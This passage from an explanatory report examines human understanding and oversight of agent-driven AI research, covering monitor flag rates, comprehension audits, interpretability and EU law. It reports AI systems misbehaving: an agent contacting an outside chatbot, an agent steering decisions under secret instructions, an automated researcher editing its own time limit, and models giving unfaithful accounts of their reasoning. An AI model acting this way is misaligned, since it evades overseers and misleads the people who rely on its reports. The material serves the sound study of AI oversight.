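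Anthropic's staff have also corrected Claude less and less often over the past year. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, as graded by Claude itself, rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76% in May. Fewer corrections could mean that the work improved, or that engineers stopped following it closely enough to object. Anthropic's example favours the first explanation, because an engineer could check each step. Claude traced tens of thousands of crashing training jobs to one obscure setting, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix.

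### The experiments and their conclusions

People can easily check the results of some experiments without understanding them. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same tests. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anyone can confirm the result by timing the code and running the tests.

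Deciding what to try next has no such test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers can therefore still contribute by overruling an agent, if they follow the work well enough to know when to do so.

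People may not judge research decisions independently of the AI agents they work with. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial of research decisions in which each person worked with an agent that had secret instructions to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the agent's influence, but it is a reason not to treat a person's approval as proof that they assessed the decision independently.

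OpenAI reports that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. Neither company's figures show how often researchers repeat an agent's experiment or examine its data before relying on the conclusion.

### The agents' activity

The companies give the most precise figures for a different kind of review, in which AI systems search the transcripts of other agents' work for signs of harmful or forbidden behaviour. At Anthropic, these monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. One or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that there are 50 to 100 million a week. People on this safety review therefore read between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. For OpenAI's coding agents, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that between one transcript in 100,000 and one in 10,000 went to further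 review.

These figures don't measure how often people review code, since an engineer can read every line of a change without opening the transcript of how the agent wrote it. A safety reviewer who opens the transcript is looking for something like sabotage and may never consider whether the code is well designed. The Anthropic figures also cover only the company's most-used internal platform, and they leave out anything seen by the engineers who gave the agents their tasks.

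A small sample can be enough if the monitors choose it well. But AI systems also filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people see them, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively test the summaries or the human review. A faster form of monitoring blocks actions before they happen. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* that in August it stopped about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents. Nobody can tell from this rate whether the monitoring works well without knowing how many decisions it should have stopped.

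In one case OpenAI disclosed, an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In Endsley's terms, the monitor had handled perception, but somebody still had to comprehend what the agent was doing and decide what to do about it.

### What staff say

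Employees' remarks about their own understanding are testimony rather than measurements. One Anthropic employee, quoted anonymously by the company, said that on some days everything works, and on others everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This employee notices the loss of understanding only when something fails, as did the practitioners who wrote about cognitive debt. Another employee had written no code for about five months.

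An earlier survey found the same worry alongside closer supervision. Anthropic (2025) questioned 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. More than half thought they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. One said they used Claude only in ways that let them fully understand what it was doing. Others spent longer on some tasks than before, partly because code they had not written took effort to understand. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem that only someone with experience would have recognised.

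People also used Claude to help them understand code. In the survey, 42% used it every day to explain existing code. The survey didn't test whether they understood the code correctly after reading those explanations.

Such testimony can mislead in either direction. People tend to overrate their understanding of familiar devices, so employees who report no loss of understanding may not have noticed it. Anthropic also chose which remarks to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing a week earlier, and that some observers suspected it of stirring up hype. That is a reason to be cautious about claims of how much Claude can do, but a company has less to gain from an employee's admission of being lost.

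### How fast the work is moving

People also have less time to absorb each advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

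According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but this estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

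METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In one model of this,

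progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. If AI doubles *L* and the company doubles *C* to keep up, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration was less than half. One could still credit AI with some of the rest, if the company bought the extra computing power because AI had given it more ideas to test.

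AI was mostly helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. People were therefore still involved in those parts and had a chance to understand the work, though METR measured the pace of progress and not their understanding. A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), also measured pace and not understanding. In it, people shortened the running time of a training script, and those who used a newer Claude model took about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older one achieved in eight.

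Faster research need not reduce people's understanding, because AI can also explain results more quickly. But when new AI systems arrive sooner, researchers' mental models of the old ones go out of date sooner. Endsley warned of this problem in systems that change after people have learned to predict them.

### One project and four kinds of understanding

In April 2026 Anthropic published a safety research project that Claude agents had carried out. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a gap that a method closes:

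(*S* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*).

Here *F* is the weak supervisor's performance alone, *C* is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and *S* is the strong model's performance after training with the weak supervisor's help. For example, if *F* were 60% and *C* were 80%, a method that brought *S* to 70% would score one half.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The comparison favours the agents, since two people working ordinary hours put in about 80 hours in a week. People chose the problem and the scoring. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them in experiments they designed themselves, and shared their findings with one another.

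| Kind of understanding | What Anthropic reported | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| What the method does | It closed 97% of the gap, but the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models | Whether the researchers could have predicted that difficulty |
| How it works | The agents' general procedure for finding it | Whether the people in charge can explain why the method succeeded |
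| Why it was designed that way | The goal and the scoring, which people chose | Whether anyone can say why the agents preferred this method to the alternatives |
| How to change it safely | Nothing beyond the difficulty at production scale | Whether a person could adapt the method and foresee what would break it |

The public record covers the first kind of understanding best, because the project had a score. The score also partly covers the third kind: the method has its present form because that form scored well. One could say the same of Thompson's evolved circuit, but these agents worked from stated hypotheses, so their records may contain reasons for particular choices. Somebody would have to read those records and check that the reasons an agent wrote down were the ones that determined its choice. Watching 800 hours of work at its original speed would take a person 20 forty-hour weeks.

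A written explanation of the method would help with the second kind, but it would not show that the people responsible had understood it. How they dealt with the method's trouble on larger models would reveal more. If they had a deep explanation, in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, they could say which feature of the original experiment the method depended on and what to change for a larger model. They would not need one to run the agents again on the larger model and keep whatever scored best, which is much what Thompson did when he moved his circuit to another part of the chip.

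## Comprehension audits and how much understanding oversight needs

The researchers in charge of that project may understand the agents' method well, but nobody has published a test of whether they do. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed a way to test this, called a comprehension audit. Independent auditors pick a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. If those people can't explain the work, the company has to hold back every system that depends on it until they can.

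### An oral examination for researchers

The auditors would spend months inside a company, with access to its code, plans and experiments. They would examine "contributions", pieces of work that change the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a new way of training a model. One contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

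The auditors prepare without telling the team and call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to cram. The meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers, and they must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

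| Depth required | Subjects | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; the research process and the reasons for changes | How the team's own work operates, and why it has that design |
| Familiarity | Key findings; analysis of results | What the work achieves |
| Little | The model's internals; root causes of its behaviour | How the trained model works |

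For the last row, a team needs to know only what the industry in general knows about deep learning, so it could pass while its model does something nobody can explain.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas, or gaps that a departing colleague left behind, and sets a deadline for closing them. A serious gap in anything central is a failure, which stops the release of dependent systems, even for internal use. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and must roll back the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

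Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional audits. In one, a team has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. It ranks the models by a combined score for accuracy, safety and performance on older tests. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team lead answers that the program leaves it out. But the code fills in any missing score with the median of the completed runs, so a model that never took the safety test could win. Nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although people had reviewed every change to the program.

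In the other audit, an engineer saw a benchmark result swing by six points, reran the test with a new random seed on a different machine, and reported the second, normal result. The engineer can list three possible causes but doesn't know which is right, and admits having no justification for discarding the first run. The team passes because the proposal treats such a mistake as an error of scientific judgement, partly so that teams have no reason to hide their mistakes. Errors of judgement are hard to separate from failures of understanding, though, because someone who thinks a normal second run makes the first one harmless has arguably misunderstood the result.

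The auditors ask the team about design rationale, failures and past changes, but don't ask it to make a change. A team that can explain the system but can't modify it, like Ryle's chess player who can recite the rules but can't play, might therefore do well in such a meeting.

### What 17 audits can reveal

Suppose that a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors pick *n* of them at random. Each one passes with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one failure is therefore

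1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a just over 99% chance of catching at least one failure, because the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%. With 16 audits, the chance of catching one is just under 99%.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

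Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest number for a large laboratory, but passing all of them doesn't rule out a fairly serious problem. If 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have only a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. Even if one contribution in six would fail, all 17 would pass about 4.5% of the time.

The formula also assumes that an audit never passes a team that should fail. If auditors caught only half the failures, *f* would effectively drop from 25% to 12.5%, and they would need 35 audits for a 99% chance. The formula further assumes that failures are independent, but they probably cluster in teams that are short of time. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors select teams based on warning signs as well as at random, which should find rare failures sooner, but only the random audits can show whether understanding across the company is rising or falling.

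Random audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding but can't fix it. In a company with 1,000 contributions, 250 of which nobody understands, 17 audits would find about four of the 250. The other 246 or so would go ahead unless the company investigated further after finding those four.

A pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or some 1,000 hours, and the company's staff about 150 hours. It would mainly record how often teams showed minor gaps in their understanding or earned only a conditional grade on a topic. It would also test whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found hardly any gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed them.

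### Fewer comments per line of code

Bodkin and colleagues had no access to a leading company, so they looked for signs of fading attention in open-source AI projects. They studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations and compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI authorship, and the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as before.

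People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, the same share as in 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower, though weighting projects by their number of active contributors removes this gap. The rate was much lower for 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. It fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout.

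The number of reviewer comments per thousand lines fell further, to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. The extra code, rather than inattention, could account for much of this drop. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would fall to 36% without anyone paying less attention in total. Each line would still get less scrutiny, which matters if the lines are equally risky. It matters less if many of them are routine, and the count included automatically generated files.

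The comparison between AI-assisted and other code is also blurred, because some AI tools leave no trace by default and their code is counted in the second group. Comments are weak evidence of understanding too, since a reviewer may understand a change perfectly and have nothing to add. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive, and would use such figures only to decide where to audit. In the fictional failure they describe, every measure of the review process had looked healthy.

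### Pressure on the auditors and the audited

No company has tried a comprehension audit, so the objections and the replies to them are both untested. The auditors might depend on the company for income or access, and so hesitate to fail a team just before a launch. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a separate board supervise the auditors and, ideally, that a law prevent companies from choosing their own. They concede that few organisations have the expertise, and that those few now rely on companies to let them in voluntarily.

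Critics might also fear that the audits would produce scapegoats. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. The proposal makes understanding a collective duty, requires nobody to explain what the whole field can't explain, and forbids companies to punish staff for a poor result. These rules give staff formal protection, but a team whose failure delays a product for months will still feel the consequences, which gives it a motive to rehearse for the audit.

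The same pressure could help, because researchers who expect to have to explain their work may read more of it in the first place. In a 1996 experiment on automation, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine's advice more carefully.

A company that paused its work would also fall behind competitors that didn't. The proposal's best solution is a legal requirement that applies to all companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but neither has agreed to tests of what its staff understand.

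### Approving without understanding

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that a person's approval doesn't show that they understood the work, because someone who understands nothing can satisfy any procedure that requires only a yes or a no. If so, approval can't replace a comprehension audit. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that the person would have given whatever the work contained. A one-word approval can still be genuine if the approver has read the reasons and would have refused under other conditions.

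An agent's explanation doesn't establish why it acted as it did. If an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one, the report could be a true account of its reasons or merely something that reviewers tend to accept. In experiments that Lumbroso cites, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People judged the answers more accurately when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

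Lumbroso therefore wants every important choice to come with a condition under which it would have been different, and proposes a two-part test of such records. Suppose the agent working on the library program recorded that it set the grace period to three days because a van collects returned books every third day, and that it would choose one day if the van came daily. A second reader, who has only this record, predicts what the agent would choose if the van came daily, and if the library repainted its front door. Someone then gives the same AI model the original request twice more, once with each change, and without the record. If the model still chooses three days when the van comes daily, the recorded reason may not have influenced the choice. If it chooses a different period when the door is repainted, something else is influencing the choice, or the model is erratic.

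These are Woodward's what-if questions, applied to a decision instead of a walkway. The test works better on an AI model than on a person, because a person would remember the first decision. But it shows only that a record predicts the model's choices, not that the choices are good. Lumbroso presents the test as a proposal and supports it with a few episodes from one person's own work.

### Answers to "how much is enough?"

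Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it to get the desired results. The paper's "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. AI can widen this gap by producing more work than people can read, or by taking over the hands-on tasks they used to learn from. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs, people can monitor them continuously in a way that human colleagues would not accept, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking. On this view, how much understanding is enough depends on how much could go wrong.

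One argument for relying on tests and monitoring is that doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. If a system behaves well in thorough tests, and monitors can stop it when it doesn't, its users may not need to know more. This works best when the tests resemble the conditions of use, since a system can fail when those conditions change, as Thompson's circuit did when he opened the windows. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Bodkin and colleagues regard monitoring as a complement to audits, partly because monitoring systems are themselves software that somebody has to understand.

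Their own answer is that people must understand the development process. A company's staff can know what data they used, what they rewarded and what went wrong, even if they can't interpret the finished model. Many faults also enter during development, and may be hard to remove or impossible to detect after training. But a team can know its process thoroughly and still be surprised by the product, as Thompson was by a circuit that his own search procedure produced.

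Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, look for a minimum that a person must not fall below. They set out three abilities, and hold that strength in one can't make up for the loss of another:

- finding errors in an output that looks plausible;
- rebuilding the reasoning behind it, under time pressure and without AI help;
- recognising when a task has gone beyond safe limits and someone should stop it.

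Software engineers would have to know a program's assumptions, the ways it can fail and the intentions behind its design, but would not have to remember the details of the programming language. To test this, an examiner might plant a bug for them to diagnose, or ask them to explain the code's rationale and then extend the code. These tasks come closer than an oral examination to testing whether someone can change a system safely. If nobody can meet the minimum, Lin and colleagues would have the organisation redesign the work, narrow the person's role or hold someone else responsible.

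They also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding drops below the threshold. Their graph of the collapse illustrates the claim but isn't based on measurements. In the Rostock experiment, people found somewhat fewer errors in chatbot code than in their own, and fewer still in code they hadn't seen before, which looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden collapse. A sudden collapse is more plausible in an emergency, when a person either works out what is wrong in time or doesn't.

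The most permissive answer lets AI systems oversee other AI systems. One OpenAI researcher has written that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of the model to read its output. Whether this is safe depends on how the reviewers are arranged. Suppose each AI reviewer recognises 90% of real problems. If three reviewers check the same work independently, only one problem in a thousand gets past all of them. Copies of one model would miss more, because they tend to share blind spots. If the reviewers instead form a chain in which each passes on only what it considers serious, a person at the end hears of 0.9³, or 73%, of the problems.

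Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as a tool, but not as a substitute for human understanding until someone makes a strong documented case that the substitution is safe. They know of no leading company that, in its ordinary work, uses a research protocol in which AI helps people supervise stronger AI. Their standard puts the burden of proof on those who would remove people, which is reasonable where a mistake could be irreversible but needlessly strict for a routine change that is easy to undo.

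Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the computer scientist Robert West think partial understanding of AI is valuable if it reveals risks before they are too deeply embedded to undo. They don't think people need to understand every line of code or every parameter, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, which reports on their editorial in *Science*. They suggest that AI systems that help design other AI systems should also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine. They also worry that people will gradually lose interest in understanding AI, which an audit could at least detect.

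### Looking inside the model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a more demanding standard in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. A model's mechanisms come from training rather than an engineer's design, so nobody can say in detail why it chooses one word over another. Amodei thought it unacceptable for people to be so ignorant of systems that might become central to the economy and national security. If a model had learned to deceive, its behaviour alone might never reveal this. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability would work like a medical scan, reliably finding most problems in a model before its release.

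Researchers can already identify many "features", which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as a particular bridge or a bug in code. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

Researchers can also trace how some features lead to others. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a Claude model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is better evidence than the recordings from the 6502 chip, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect.

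The same work shows why a model's own account isn't enough. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path inside it estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when it was asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their method captured only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short, simple prompts, and that people needed hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent's working session can be thousands of times longer than that. Explaining one answer also doesn't show that the model will never behave differently. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues still considered it unreasonable to expect researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour.

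So a rule that people must understand a model's internals before releasing it would, for now, forbid every release. This is a reason to set some other requirement now rather than wait for the research. The research is still worth doing, because it can reveal particular problems long before it explains a whole model.

### Trusting a compiler

Most programmers never read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, yet few people think programmers have lost control of their programs. Languages that hide the machine's details let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. Chan and colleagues draw on this example to suggest that AI could improve oversight, but they add that compiler bugs, though rare, can cause subtle problems.

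The comparison with a compiler is a good reason not to demand that people read everything, but it fails in several ways for an agent that works from a request in plain English. The rules of a programming language fix the meaning of a program before the compiler starts, so "0.20 * days" is unambiguous. If the request is for "fines with three days' grace", the agent has to decide whether the fine for a book four days late covers one day (20 cents) or all four (80 cents). Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe this as delegating discretion as well as action.

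A programmer who uses a compiler keeps the source code and changes the program by editing that code and recompiling it, so they never have to understand the machine instructions. With a coding agent, the next change usually starts from the code the agent wrote, and the request that explained its purpose may have been lost when the session ended. A team could keep its requests and have the agent rebuild everything from them each time, but the agent might interpret the same sentence differently from one rebuild to the next.

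Trust in compilers also rests on long experience. Thousands of people use the same compiler, so when one of them finds a bug, its makers can fix it for everybody. Some people also understand the compiler, as Naur's group A understood theirs. What an agent produces is new each time, and nobody understands the agent in that way. An agent's training may also have rewarded it for work that people or tests accept, even when it is wrong, so the agent may tend to make bad output look good in a way that a compiler doesn't.

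The comparison holds much better where people have written an exact specification and a proof checker confirms that the system meets it, though someone still has to understand the specification.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that say what an overseer must understand. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker of a high-risk AI system must supply it in such a way that the people overseeing it are able to:

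- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

These abilities mostly involve knowing what a system does and where it fails. An overseer might have all five without knowing why the system was designed as it was, or how it works beyond what is needed to interpret its output. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes an earlier draft that required overseers to "fully understand" the capacities and limitations. The final wording replaces "fully" with "properly", which is more realistic but leaves a great deal to the judgment of whoever applies it. The law also requires makers to enable this understanding, and it is easier to show that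 they have done so than to show that a particular overseer has it.

It will be some time before anyone can judge the results, because a law in force since July 2026, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed the duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Article 14 also concerns oversight while a system is in use. It doesn't cover whether the system's developers understood their own research, which a comprehension audit would test.

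### Five acts of oversight

The rival answers conflict less once oversight is divided into separate acts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish monitoring a system from intervening in it. They point out that intervening requires both the understanding to see that something must be done and the power to do it. Passi and Singh similarly observe that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Oversight can be divided further into five acts, each needing a different kind of understanding.

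| Act | Understanding it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Approve a change | What the change does, and why the existing design is as it is |
| Detect a fault | What the system does, and what it ought to do |
| Diagnose the fault | How the system works, down to the parts that someone could repair |
| Correct it | How to change the system safely |
| Decide on release | What the system will do outside the tests, and where people's understanding of it ends |

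Approval is useful only if the approver would have refused a bad change. To recognise a bad change, the approver has to know what it does and what the old design was protecting. Duncan needed to know only what the continuous rods did to refuse the Hyatt Regency's second set of rods; he didn't need a theory of how steel fails. If nobody recorded the reasons for a design, a person can still approve a change by working out its effects from scratch, but this takes much longer than reading a note.

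A person detects a fault by comparing what happens with what should happen. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* lists typical faults in papers by an automated research system called The AI Scientist. Anyone can spot a figure that appears twice, but to notice that the code doesn't carry out the paper's main idea, a reader has to understand the idea and compare it with the code. Other faults can't be detected from the result alone. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran past a time limit, the same system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The finished result could look normal, so a supervisor would have to examine how the system reached it. *AI and the PI* warns that this process is becoming harder for heads of laboratories to inspect, although they remain accountable for the results. Monitoring by AI can help a great deal here, provided somebody has specified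 what counts as wrong.

Detecting faults well also means leaving sound work alone, which people in the air traffic control simulation did not reliably do.

Diagnosis requires knowledge of the mechanism, because the same symptom can have several causes. An operator who sees a reservoir cooling may suspect the heater or a leak, and only someone who knows how water and energy flow through the plant can tell which readings would distinguish the two. This knowledge need not cover every level of the system. Rasmussen's technicians found faulty components by following the signal, with little electronic theory. Similarly, a team whose training runs keep crashing can find a bad setting without understanding the model. But if the fault is a tendency of the model itself, such as deceiving its users, there is no faulty component to find, and a full diagnosis would require the interpretability that Amodei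 hoped for.

People can sometimes correct a fault without diagnosing it. Thompson repeated his search after moving the circuit, and a company can retrain a model until the bad behaviour stops appearing in tests. This requires a test that covers everything that matters. Without one, the person making the correction has to foresee its side effects, which requires knowing how the system works and why. Group B could add features to the compiler that worked as intended, but only group A could see that they would ruin its structure. The students who extended their own web pages equally well with weaker understanding are a fair counterexample, though their programs were small and they could test each change immediately.

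People deciding whether to release a system have to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so they have to judge whether the tests resemble real use and what would happen if they don't. They can't understand every part of a large system themselves, and don't have to if they can rely on others who do, but they have to know which parts nobody understands. A company's leaders might reasonably release a model whose internals nobody understands if they had tested it widely and could withdraw it within an hour. The release would be much harder to justify if the model were going to design its successor, because withdrawing it would not remove a flaw it had already passed on. Comprehension audits would be most useful in that case, because finding that nobody can explain how the safety scores were calculated is a reason to wait even if the scores are excellent.
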